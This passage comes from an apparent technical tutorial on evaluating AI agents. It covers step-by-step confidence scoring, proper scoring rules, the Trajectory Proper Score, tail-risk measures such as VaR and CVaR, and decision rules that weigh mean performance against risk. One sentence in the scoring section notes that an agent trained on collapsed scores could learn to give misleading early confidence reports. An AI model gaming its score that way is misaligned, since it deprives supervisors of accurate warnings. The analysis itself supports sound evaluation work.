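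The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) is the mistake penalty from the first section, and it equals about 2.57 at a threshold of 0.72. The high scores have a net benefit of −0.43, the low scores have 0, and the spread scores have 0.40. An agent with the high scores would do better to hand over everything, despite its AUROC of 0.83.

Decision curve analysis, which comes from medical statistics, plots net benefit over a range of thresholds so that readers can find the one that matches how they weigh false positives against false negatives. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method is closely related to the common summary metrics. Accuracy is a rescaled expected loss that weights both kinds of error equally. The Brier score is the expected loss averaged uniformly over thresholds from 0 to 1. When a model's scores are calibrated,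 AUROC is also an average of expected losses, but its weights come from the model's own distribution of scores. Comparing two models by AUROC therefore effectively applies a different weighting of false positives and false negatives to each model.

The main argument for a summary score that averages over possible costs is that costs are often uncertain when someone has to choose a model. But most of the average may come from costs that nobody considers plausible. The threshold for the refund agent described earlier ranged from 0.60 to 0.72, depending on how busy the support desk was, and the Brier score gives that range only 12% of its weight. Flores and colleagues propose averaging over the plausible range alone, which seems the best option when the costs are roughly known. There is no reason to average if the costs are known exactly.

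### Confidence at every step

Many agents now report a probability at each step of a task. Let *F*ₜ be the reported probability, at step *t*, that the whole task will eventually succeed, and let *Y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The truthful report is

$$q_t = P(Y = 1 \mid \text{everything observed up to step } t)$$

An evaluator could estimate *q*ₜ by restarting the agent many times from the same point and counting how often it succeeds. The true value can rise after a useful search and fall after a mistake.

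Confidence in each step is not enough to calculate the probability that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that both depend on one fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a report of 0.5 for each is calibrated, and multiplying the reports gives 0.25. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

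AUROC is also harder to interpret when evaluators pool steps from many runs. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that confidence can rank a step correctly because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the run is near its end. Only the second shows that the agent can judge its own progress. Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its eventual success on recorded runs and compared its confidence with a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output:

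| Environment | AUROC of trained confidence | AUROC of step number and length |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In two of the three environments, predictions that ignored the agent's confidence would have had a higher AUROC than predictions based on it. When Hathidara trained the agent on live ALFWorld tasks, it became better at recognizing early which tasks it would fail, but not at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

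### Why collapsing a run into one number fails

Researchers often evaluate step-by-step confidence by reducing each run's reports to one number, such as the last, the average or the lowest, and then applying an ordinary metric. Bouchard and Chauhan found that changing the rule for combining one token-probability score across steps moved its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.23 for the same model and tasks.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) shows that none of the usual metrics uniquely favours truthful reports at every step. AUROC on the collapsed number has the invariance described above. **Trajectory ECE**, the ECE of the collapsed number across runs, gives a perfect score to an agent that always reports the overall success rate, as ordinary ECE does. Pooling reports from different steps can also let underconfidence early in the runs cancel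 overconfidence later. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed average gap between confidence and success separately for each step.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but only for the number it receives. Raghu and colleagues show what goes wrong with a two-step task. At the first step the true probability of success is 0.5, and at the second it becomes 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chance. The table gives the expected Brier score for three ways of reporting, where lower is better. The last column gives the score when each step is scored separately, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

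| Reports at step 1, then step 2 | Last report | Average report | Lowest report | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.7 or 0.3 (truthful) | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.230 | 0.237 |
| 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.283 | 0.210 | 0.403 |

If the evaluator averages the reports, the agent scores better by exaggerating at the second step, because this offsets the less informed first report. If the evaluator uses the lowest report, the agent scores better by claiming certainty at the first step. If only the last report counts, the first has no effect on the score. An agent trained on one of these scores could learn to give misleading early reports, which a supervisor would need in order to step in.

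### The Trajectory Proper Score

The **Trajectory Proper Score** (TPS) of Raghu and colleagues avoids the collapse. It applies a proper scoring rule *S* to every report and takes a weighted sum over the *T* steps:

$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(F_t, Y)$$

The evaluator fixes the weights in advance, and they must all be positive. By default they decline steadily, so a three-step run has weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Early steps get more weight because an early warning leaves more time to act.

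The proof applies to each step separately, so the steps don't have to be independent. Given what the agent knows at step *t*, the expected value of *S* is highest only when *F*ₜ = *q*ₜ. Since every weight is positive, other steps can't offset the loss from any other report. The last column of the table above is a TPS with the Brier score, written as a penalty, and truthful reporting has the lowest value.

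Raghu and colleagues tested the difference on Tau2-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, using the model Gemma 4 31B. In the 201 runs with a clear outcome, 44% succeeded, but the model's stated confidence was mostly near 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They recalibrated these values with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to observed success, and got 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47.

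| | AUROC for failures | TPS, log score | Step-by-step Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.623 | −6.351 | 0.543 |
| After recalibration | 0.611 | −0.679 | 0.243 |
| Constant success rate | 0.500 | −0.687 | 0.247 |

AUROC changed by about 0.3 standard errors, and the TPS changed by about 43 standard errors. AUROC changed only because the researchers fitted separate curves to two halves of the data. When they kept the ranking fixed, AUROC stayed the same.

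The figure of 43 depends heavily on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The researchers capped probabilities at 0.999999, so claiming certainty in a run that fails incurs a penalty of 13.8 points, while claiming 0.95 incurs 3.0. The penalty still falls by more than half with the Brier score, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the log score. An agent with a threshold of 0.72 would act at nearly every step if it used the stated confidence and at none if it used the recalibrated confidence, much as in the five-request example.

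Recalibration corrected the scale but added almost no information. The recalibrated confidence beats a constant forecast by only 0.008 on the log score, so this model's reports were little help in deciding which runs to interrupt. An evaluator should always report the constant forecast alongside the TPS, because without it the improvement from −6.351 to −0.679 looks like a much bigger success than it is.

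### Runs that never finish

All of these metrics need to know whether the task succeeded, and evaluators often discard runs that reach a step limit first. On WebShop, Raghu and colleagues started 500 runs:

| How the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| Completed, with a known outcome | 163 |
| Reached the limit of 30 steps | 145 |
| Stopped because of malformed output | 192 |

They excluded the malformed runs because an agent that can't produce a valid action is probably struggling, so including those runs would break the assumption that the stopping rule itself carries no information about success. Scoring only the completed runs drops 145 of the remaining 308, or 47.08%. The dropped runs were about three times as long as the completed ones, which suggests harder tasks, but the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

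The exact version of TPS scores an unfinished run by averaging its scores for success and failure, weighted by the chance that the run would have succeeded if it had continued. The researchers did not have this probability for WebShop, so they set it to zero, treating every unfinished run as a failure. Including these runs raised the score from −0.816 to −0.657. The recalibrated confidence averaged about 0.38, so counting a run as a failure brought only a small penalty, and the higher score doesn't show that the agent's confidence was better than it had seemed. The score of a constant forecast rose slightly more, which reduced the agent's advantage over it from 0.012 to 0.009.

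Assuming that a run would have failed because it reached its limit is also questionable. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the researchers restarted runs that had reached their limit. Of the 87 with enough usable continuations, 68% never succeeded, but 23% succeeded more than half the time. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, a related paper by the same researchers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents the WebShop and Tau2-Bench results as two reproducible examples of how standard evaluations go wrong. An operator should go further and count the malformed runs as well, because an order that never goes through fails the customer whatever the cause. Only a third of the 500 runs reached an outcome.

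### What a perfect trace leaves out

Even if an agent reported *q*ₜ exactly at every step, a supervisor would not know whether stepping in would help. Two runs can both have a 30% chance of success, one because of a mistake a human could fix and the other because the item is out of stock. Lin and colleagues call the missing quantity the intervention advantage, the gain in utility from intervening now rather than letting the agent continue.

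The trace also omits how bad a failure would be. Raghu and colleagues list this as a limitation of TPS, which handles only success or failure and would need to be extended to graded outcomes. Suppose two agents succeed in 95% of runs and correctly report a 0.95 chance of success at every step, and a success is worth 10. Each of the first agent's failures loses 4, the loss from a handover. For the second agent, 90% of failures also lose 4, but the other 10% lose 1,000.

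| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported chance of success | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected TPS | Same | Same |
| Expected utility per run | 9.30 | 4.32 |
| Loss in the worst 1 in 200 runs | 4 | 1,000 |

The difference lies entirely in the 5% of runs that fail, and finding it requires a record of the losses in those runs.

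## How the tail of an outcome distribution is measured

The two agents at the end of the previous section succeed equally often, but the second loses 1,000 in 0.5% of its runs. An evaluator who has recorded the loss from every run still has to summarize the bad ones, and not all common measures distinguish these agents. The 99th-percentile loss is 4 for both, but the average loss in the worst 1% of runs is 4 for the first agent and 502 for the second.

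*Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) applies both measures to an agent's total loss over a trajectory. It distinguishes risk, which is a property of the losses that follow from acting on beliefs, from uncertainty, which is a property of the beliefs themselves. An unsure agent can be low-risk if little is at stake, and a confident agent with a wrong model can be high-risk. The paper's combined index multiplies the tail loss by the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which measures how spread out they are. A completely certain agent therefore scores zero however much it loses, so it seems better to report tail loss and entropy separately.

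### Two policies with nearly equal averages

Duffey compares an aggressive and a cautious policy in a small simulated environment. The environment starts in a normal state and, at each of 20 steps, has a 2% chance of entering a bad state that it never leaves. Each step in the normal state gives the aggressive policy a utility of 1.2 and the cautious one 1.0. Both receive −2 for each step in the bad state, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 on entering it. A run violates the constraint if its total utility is −40 or lower.

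Duffey estimated the results from 200,000 simulated runs per policy, but this example is simple enough to solve exactly. Everything depends on *N*, the number of normal steps before the bad state begins. If the change takes effect at the start of a step, then

$$P(N=n) = 0.02 \times 0.98^{n} \ \text{ for } n = 0,\dots,19, \qquad P(N=20) = 0.98^{20} = 0.668$$

| Bad state begins | Probability | Loss, cautious | Loss, aggressive |
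|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2.00% | 40 | 50 |
| Step 2 | 1.96% | 37 | 46.8 |
| Step 3 | 1.92% | 34 | 43.6 |
| Step 4 | 1.88% | 31 | 40.4 |
| Step 5 | 1.84% | 28 | 37.2 |
| Steps 6 to 20 | 23.63% | 25 down to −17 | 34 down to −10.8 |
| Never | 66.76% | −20 | −24 |

A run has 16.287 normal steps and 3.713 bad ones on average, and a 33.2% chance of entering the bad state. The mean utilities are therefore

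$$\text{cautious: } 16.287 - 2 \times 3.713 = 8.86$$

$$\text{aggressive: } 1.2 \times 16.287 - 2 \times 3.713 - 10 \times 0.332 = 8.80$$

### Six measures of the same runs

**Variance** is the average squared distance from the mean. It uses every run, and a run above the mean raises it as much as a run the same distance below. A 1% chance of winning 100 and a 1% chance of losing 100 both have a variance of 99.

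**Violation probability** is the chance that a run breaks a stated constraint. With the limit at −40, the cautious policy reaches it only if the bad state begins at step 1, which has a probability of 2%. The aggressive policy reaches it if the bad state begins at any of the first four steps, so its violation probability is 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%. This measure ignores the size of the breach and can be very sensitive to the chosen limit. Moving the limit to −41 would reduce the cautious policy's figure to zero and the aggressive policy's to 5.9%.

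**Value at risk** (VaR) fixes the probability instead and reports the loss. With *L* for the loss,

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{x : P(L > x) \le \alpha\}$$

At α = 5%, it is 34 for the cautious policy and 43.6 for the aggressive one. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst α of cases, and find it strange that risk managers ask for this so often. VaR would stay the same even if every loss beyond it were a hundred times larger.

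**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR), which many papers call expected shortfall, is the average loss in those worst cases. For the aggressive policy, the worst 5% consists of all the runs that turn bad at steps 1 and 2, plus 1.04 percentage points of those that turn bad at step 3:

$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{0.02 \times 50 + 0.0196 \times 46.8 + 0.0104 \times 43.6}{0.05} = 47.4$$

The same calculation gives 37.6 for the cautious policy. CVaR depends on both how often large losses occur and how large they are, but different combinations of the two within the tail can give the same value. If all other runs lose nothing, a one-in-100 chance of losing 100 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000 both have a 5% CVaR of 20.

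The **worst case** is the largest possible loss, here 40 and 50, regardless of its probability. In a simulation, an evaluator sees only the largest loss so far, and more runs can produce a larger one.

**Entropic risk** averages over all runs but gives larger losses exponentially more weight:

$$\rho_\theta(L) = \frac{1}{\theta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta L}\big]$$

When θ is small, entropic risk is close to the expected loss plus θ/2 times the variance. As θ grows, it approaches the worst-case loss. At θ = 0.1, a loss of 50 has 2.7 times the weight of a loss of 40. Choosing θ is difficult because it has no everyday interpretation like "the worst 5%". Entropic risk can also be infinite if extreme losses are not rare enough. *Convex and coherent risk measures* (Föllmer and Schied, 2008) covers it in a survey of the field.

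| | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Variance | 348 | 577 |
| Violation probability | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| 5% VaR | 34.0 | 43.6 |
| 5% CVaR | 37.6 | 47.4 |
| Worst case | 40 | 50 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 14.0 | 23.4 |

The cautious policy is better on every row, including the mean. Duffey concludes that the aggressive policy should fail the test "despite competitive expected utility", but it would also lose narrowly on expected utility alone. The example therefore shows that policies with nearly equal averages can have very different tails, but not that there is a trade-off between the average and the tail. Duffey also describes an agent for which the two do conflict, but gives no numbers.

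### Averaging exactly the worst 5%

The calculation of CVaR had to split a group of identical runs. Losses of 43.6 or more occur in 5.88% of the aggressive policy's runs, which is more than the 5% required. Acerbi and Tasche subtract the excess:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L\,\mathbf{1}\{L \ge \text{VaR}_\alpha\}\big] - \text{VaR}_\alpha\big(P(L \ge \text{VaR}_\alpha) - \alpha\big)\Big)$$

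A common shortcut averages every loss at or above VaR, which gives 46.8 here. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR gives 48.4. Duffey's written formula uses the first method, but the reported estimate of 47.443 fits the exact definition, so the code probably didn't follow the formula. The definitions agree when losses vary continuously, but they can differ when an agent produces a limited set of outcomes, such as refunds of a fixed amount. Agents often do, so an evaluator should check which definition a published figure uses.

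*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that the exact version of CVaR changes continuously with α, while VaR and the shortcut can jump. If an agent has a 4% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise loses nothing, its VaR is 1,000 at α = 3.9% and 0 at α = 4%. Its CVaR is 1,000 at both levels and falls gradually as α rises above 4%.

They also show that CVaR equals the solution of a minimization problem:

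$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{s}\Big\{ s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-s,\,0)\big] \Big\}$$

VaR is a value of *s* that attains the minimum. For the aggressive policy, setting *s* to 43.6 gives 43.6 + (0.02 × 6.4 + 0.0196 × 3.2)/0.05 = 47.4, as before. This form is convenient for optimization and also helps with scoring CVaR forecasts.

### Coherence, and why VaR can penalize diversification

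Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four **coherent**. For losses, the properties are:

- **Monotonicity.** If one policy never loses more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a certain loss of 5 raises the risk by 5.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
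- **Subadditivity.** The risk of two activities together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Value at risk (VaR) is not subadditive. Suppose a company can give one trading agent an account of 1,000 or give two agents accounts of 500 each. Each agent has a 4% chance of losing its whole account, and the two agents fail independently.

| | One agent with 1,000 | Two agents with 500 each |
|---|---|---|
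| Expected loss | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of any loss | 4% | 7.84% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | 4% | 0.16% |
| 5% VaR | 0 | 500 |
| 5% CVaR | 800 | 516 |

Splitting the money between two agents makes a total loss 25 times less likely, and CVaR falls as it should, but VaR rises from 0 to 500. The single agent's 4% chance of failure is below the 5% cutoff, so it doesn't affect VaR. With two agents, the chance that at least one fails is above 5%. A company that limited VaR would therefore have an incentive to put everything in one account.

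CVaR cannot fail in this way, and Acerbi and Tasche give a short proof for a finite sample. In 1,000 runs of both activities together, the combined CVaR is the average combined loss over the 50 runs where that loss is largest. The first activity's losses in those 50 runs can't add up to more than its own 50 largest losses, and the same holds for the second. The combined average is therefore at most the sum of the two activities' averages over their own 50 largest losses.

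Subadditivity matters when parts of a system have separate risk limits. Acerbi and Tasche give the example of a bank whose branches each hold enough capital for their own risk. If the risk measure is subadditive, the regulator knows that the branches' total capital is enough for the whole bank, whereas under VaR it may not be. An operator that gives each of its agents a separate risk limit has the same reason to prefer CVaR. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its 2016 rules for market risk.

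Artzner and colleagues also show that a coherent measure can be written as the largest expected loss over a set of alternative probability distributions, or scenarios. For 5% CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as it was originally. Raising the probabilities of the aggressive policy's three worst outcomes to 40%, 39.2% and 20.8% gives an expected loss of 47.4. An evaluator who suspects that the simulator makes bad outcomes too rare can therefore also use CVaR as a stress test.

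Of the other measures, the worst case is coherent and variance is not. A policy that earns either 0 or 10 has a higher variance than one that always earns 0, although it never does worse. Entropic risk lacks positive homogeneity. Doubling every payoff in the cautious policy's environment would more than triple its entropic risk at θ = 0.1, from 14.0 to 48.6. Acerbi and Tasche regard an incoherent measure of risk as no measure of risk at all. Requiring positive homogeneity seems too strict, because if a loss of 100 would be survivable and a loss of 200 would mean ruin, doubling the stakes should more than double the risk. Entropic risk also never penalizes splitting money between agents in the way VaR does.

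### Scoring forecasts of the tail

A system may forecast its own tail losses, or an evaluator may have two simulators that predict different ones. Comparing such forecasts requires a score like the proper scoring rules in the first section. A measure is **elicitable** if there is a score whose expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports the measure's true value. The mean is elicitable, with squared error as a suitable score. VaR is also elicitable when it is unique. For a forecast *v*, the usual score is

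$$S(v, L) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(v - L) & \text{if } L \le v \\ (1-\alpha)\,(L - v) & \text{if } L > v \end{cases}$$

At α = 5%, each point of loss above the forecast is penalized 19 times as heavily as each point below it, so the best forecast is the level that only 5% of losses exceed.

No such score exists for CVaR alone, as Gneiting (2009) proves in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. The proof needs only two loss distributions. The numbers here are invented, but follow Gneiting's construction:

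| | Losses | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0 in 95% of runs, 20 in 2.5%, 100 in 2.5% | 60 |
| Policy 2 | 40 in 95% of runs, 60 in 5% | 60 |
| A coin flip between them before each run | A half-and-half mixture | 65 |

If a suitable score existed, a forecast of 60 would have the lowest expected score for policy 1 and for policy 2. The mixture's expected score is the average of the two policies' expected scores, so 60 would also be its best forecast. But the mixture's true CVaR is 65, because its worst 5% includes some of policy 2's losses of 40 in place of policy 1's losses of 20.

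Gneiting called this result disconcerting, and it led to a debate about whether anyone could test CVaR forecasts at all. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, largely resolved it by proving that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions. Variance behaves in a similar way, since it isn't elicitable alone but is elicitable together with the mean. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of scores for the pair. One simple member, rewritten for losses, with *v* and *c* as the forecasts of VaR and CVaR and *k* as any positive scale, is

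$$S(v, c, L) = e^{-c/k}\Big( v + \frac{\max(L - v,\,0)}{\alpha} - c - k \Big)$$

The first two terms in the brackets come from the minimization formula, so the best *v* is VaR for any *c*, and the expected value of those two terms is then the true CVaR. With *v* set to VaR, the expected score is lowest when *c* equals the true CVaR. With *k* = 10, the correct forecasts for the aggressive policy have an expected score of −0.087. Using the cautious policy's figures as forecasts for the aggressive policy gives 0.12, which is worse.

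*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2013) describes a simpler two-step approach. Once VaR is fixed, CVaR is the mean of the losses beyond it, which is easy to score.

A comparative score can also detect uninformative forecasts that a simple check would pass. Fissler and colleagues simulated returns whose average changed from one period to the next. One forecaster knew the current average, and the other knew only the long-run distribution of returns. The second forecaster passed the traditional test, which checks whether risk estimates are consistent with the returns that follow. Its estimates were correct given what it knew, much like the constant forecasts in the section on calibration. Scoring the two forecasters against each other showed that the better-informed one had an advantage.

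Given enough recorded losses from a policy, an evaluator can still measure CVaR directly by averaging the worst 5%, without any scoring function. Elicitability matters for comparing *forecasts* of CVaR, especially when the forecast changes from case to case and each case produces only one loss.

### Comparing distributions without choosing α

VaR and CVaR both depend on α, and an evaluator could choose a value that favours a particular policy. **Stochastic dominance** avoids this by requiring one policy to be at least as good at every level:

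- **First-order dominance** means that a policy's VaR is no higher than the other's at every α, and lower at some.
- **Second-order dominance** means the same for CVaR.

Anyone who prefers more utility to less should accept a policy that has first-order dominance. Second-order dominance is enough if they are also risk-averse, meaning they would never prefer a gamble to receiving its average for certain.

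In Duffey's original example, neither policy has first-order dominance, because the cautious policy loses less in every run that turns bad but earns less (20 versus 24) in the two-thirds of runs that never do. The cautious policy does have second-order dominance. Its CVaR is about 10 points lower for small α and still 0.07 lower at α = 100%, where CVaR is the expected loss. A risk-averse operator therefore has no reason to choose the aggressive policy, whatever α they use. But the means become equal if the aggressive policy's payoff rises only slightly, from 1.2 to 1 + 10/49 (about 1.204), and above that level the dominance disappears.

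*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) recommends second-order comparisons for metrics such as toxicity and safety, where the worst outputs matter most. It argues that first-order comparisons, which earlier work on language models used, do not assess the bad tail. This objection applies mainly to the approximate tests that researchers use in practice. Exact first-order dominance implies second-order dominance, so the dominant distribution can't have a worse tail. But an approximate test tolerates small violations, which may occur among the severe outcomes.

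### A version with a real trade-off

Raising the aggressive policy's normal payoff to 1.3 makes the choice harder. Its mean rises to 10.42, well above the cautious policy's 8.86, while its 5% CVaR barely changes, from 47.4 to 47.3. The extra payoff adds little in the worst runs because they have almost no normal steps. The violation probability is still 7.8%. Neither policy now dominates the other in either sense, and the CVaR comparison depends on α:

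| α | CVaR, cautious | CVaR, aggressive at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| 5% | 37.6 | 47.3 |
| 10% | 33.8 | 43.1 |
| 25% | 21.1 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 75% | −5.1 | −5.2 |
| 100% | −8.9 | −10.4 |

The policies have equal CVaR at α = 74%. Conventional tail levels are much smaller, and at all of them the cautious policy has the better CVaR. Lowering α below 2% does not change CVaR, because all the runs in that range turn bad at step 1 and CVaR already equals the worst case.

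The ranking by VaR reverses at a much lower α. At α = 30%, VaR is −11 for the cautious policy and −6.1 for the aggressive one, so the cautious policy looks better. At α = 35%, the figures are −20 and −26, and the aggressive policy looks better. The ranking switches at 33.2%, the chance of entering the bad state, because above that level VaR reflects only the result of a run in which nothing went wrong.

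The ranking by entropic risk also reverses as θ increases. At θ = 0.01, entropic risk is −6.97 for the cautious policy and −7.09 for the aggressive one, so the aggressive policy ranks slightly better. At θ = 0.02, the values are −4.78 and −3.21, so the cautious policy ranks better. Few operators could say in advance which of these two θ values describes their attitude to risk. They could more easily say whether they would give up 1.56 points of average utility per run to lower the 5% CVaR by 9.8.

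## Rules for trading expected performance against tail risk

An operator choosing between the cautious policy and the modified aggressive one needs a rule for weighing mean performance against tail risk. The operator can combine the two in a weighted score, set a limit on tail risk, apply a nonlinear utility function, or compare the outcomes that each policy has a set probability of reaching.

### Four rules applied to two policies

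Each rule has a number that the operator must choose, and the verdict depends on it:

| Rule | Number to choose | The cautious policy wins when |
|---|---|---|
| Mean − *k* × 5% CVaR | *k* | *k* > 0.16 |
| Limit on violation probability | ε | 2% ≤ ε < 7.8% |
| Limit on 5% CVaR | κ | 37.6 ≤ κ < 47.3 |
| Exponential utility | θ | θ > 0.011 |
| Fixed penalty for each violation | *F* | *F* > 27 |
| Outcome reached with probability 1 − α | α | α < 33.2% |

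In a **weighted score**, *k* is the amount of mean utility that the operator would give up to lower CVaR by one point. At *k* = 0.1 the aggressive policy scores 5.69 and the cautious one 5.10. At *k* = 0.2 the cautious policy leads, with 1.35 to 0.96. The worst 5% of runs count in both the mean and the CVaR, so each has 1 + *k*/0.05 times the weight of any other run. The policies tie at *k* = 0.16, where this ratio is 4.2. An operator who thinks a point lost in a disastrous run matters five times as much as one lost in an ordinary run should therefore choose the cautious policy. If the score uses 50% CVaR instead, the tie moves to *k* = 0.54.

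Under a **risk limit**, policies that exceed the limit are removed, and the rest are compared by their means. Duffey calls a policy admissible if its violation probability is at most ε and its CVaR is at most κ. If ε is below 2%, neither policy passes, and the system should escalate to a human or abort. If ε is 7.8% or more, both pass, and the aggressive policy is chosen for its higher mean. A policy gains nothing from being far below the limit, and no mean is high enough to compensate for exceeding it.

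*Decision-Oriented Uncertainty Quantification for Risk Control in Earth System Spatiotemporal Foundation Models* (Lu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses both rules for decisions such as whether to issue a flood or storm warning. For risk-averse users, the system scores each action by a weighted combination of mean loss and CVaR. If the user sets a risk budget, the system discards every action whose estimated upper risk exceeds it and takes the remaining action with the lowest loss. If no action remains, it abstains, requests an inspection or takes a predefined conservative action.

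A **curved utility function** transforms each run's total before averaging. The exponential function −*e*^(−θ*U*) gives the same ranking as entropic risk. At the tie, θ = 0.011, the operator would give up about 2.1 points to avoid a coin flip to win or lose 20. That amount may be easier to judge than θ itself. A simpler version subtracts a penalty *F* from every run that violates the constraint. The two means become 8.86 − 0.02*F* and 10.42 − 0.078*F*, which are equal when *F* is about 27.

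Under a **guarantee**, policies are ranked by the utility that each reaches with a set probability. This utility is VaR with the sign reversed, so the ranking flips at the same α as the VaR ranking did in the previous section.

### Prediction sets for agents that want a guarantee

Calibrated probabilities suit an agent that maximizes expected utility. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* shows that an agent that wants a guarantee can instead use a prediction set and follow the max–min rule, which picks the action with the best worst case inside the set.

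Simeone gives a short proof. Let *V* be the highest utility that an action reaches with probability at least 1 − α. The states in which it reaches *V* form a set with that probability, and the action's worst utility in the set is at least *V*. No other set with enough probability can have a higher worst utility, because the action would then reach that higher utility with probability 1 − α. Therefore

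$$V_\alpha(a) = \max_{C:\,P(s \in C)\,\ge\,1-\alpha}\ \min_{s \in C} u(s,a)$$

and choosing the best action on the left is the same as choosing the best combination of action and set on the right.

The paper's main experiment uses chest X-rays. The table shows its utilities, with invented probabilities for one patient:

| True condition | Probability | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
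|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 15% | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 3% | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Pneumonia | 2% | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| **Expected utility** | | 8.03 | 2.37 | 3.28 | 4.84 |
| **Worst case, normal or COVID-19** | | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An expected-utility maximizer takes no action. An agent that wants a 95% guarantee can use the set containing "normal" and "COVID-19", so it orders more tests. If an 80% guarantee is enough, the set needs only "normal", and the agent takes no action.

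In practice nobody knows the true probabilities. Conformal prediction uses separate cases with known outcomes to adjust the sets until they contain the truth often enough. The coverage guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. On the X-rays, the best response to a calibrated model had the highest average utility, but it took no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. The prediction-set method, with α at 2%, cut this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a second experiment, the method made 75% fewer recommendations of films that the user had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, but average utility fell by 15%.

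The guarantee holds only on average over cases. If an agent makes a payment in 10% of cases, a 95% guarantee over all cases could still hold if half of the payments turned out worse than guaranteed. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* therefore extends the method so that the guarantee holds separately for each action taken. The prediction sets also have to suit the decision. In the weather study by Lu and colleagues, intervals that contained 90.1% of the forecast values covered only 84.9% of the losses from the resulting actions.

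The max–min rule also ignores anything outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct this for agents that care about expected loss. They prove that the highest expected loss consistent with the set's coverage is

$$\ell_{\text{in}} + \alpha \max(\ell_{\text{out}} - \ell_{\text{in}},\, 0)$$

where the two terms are the action's largest losses inside and outside the set. Suppose one action can lose 10 inside the set and 1,000 outside it, while another can lose 20 inside and 30 outside. The max–min rule picks the first. With α = 5%, Wang and Dobriban's formula gives 59.5 for the first and 20.5 for the second, so their rule picks the second. In their experiments, this approach reduced critical mistakes most when errors outside the set were costly.

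### Does severity belong in the utility function?

An expected-utility theorist could reply that the problem in the X-ray experiment is the utility table, not the decision rule. The researchers built the table with AI assistance. If a patient is either healthy or has COVID-19, doing nothing has a higher expected utility than ordering more tests until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%, which seems far too high. Changing the utility of leaving COVID-19 untreated from 0 to −40 would lower the threshold to 11%. On this view, an operator who dislikes severe outcomes should give them lower utilities. A separate risk term would then be redundant, and could count the same harm twice.

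One argument for separate risk terms is that operators often can't say how bad the worst outcomes are. But some risk rules also need accurate utilities. If the X-ray table had given untreated COVID-19 a utility of 5, the max–min rule would also have chosen no action for the patient above. A limit on how often patients with COVID-19 go untreated would work whatever utilities the table contained. This argument therefore supports limits on clearly defined events much better than it supports CVaR, which calculates losses from those utilities.

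Another defence is that probabilities are uncertain, especially for rare events. In the two-policy example, the aggressive policy has the higher mean only if the chance of entering the bad state is below 2.9% per step. The assumed chance is 2%, so a modest error would reverse the ranking. Expected-utility theorists can handle this by assigning probabilities to the possible values of that chance and averaging over them, which is the better approach when the evaluator has grounds for those probabilities.

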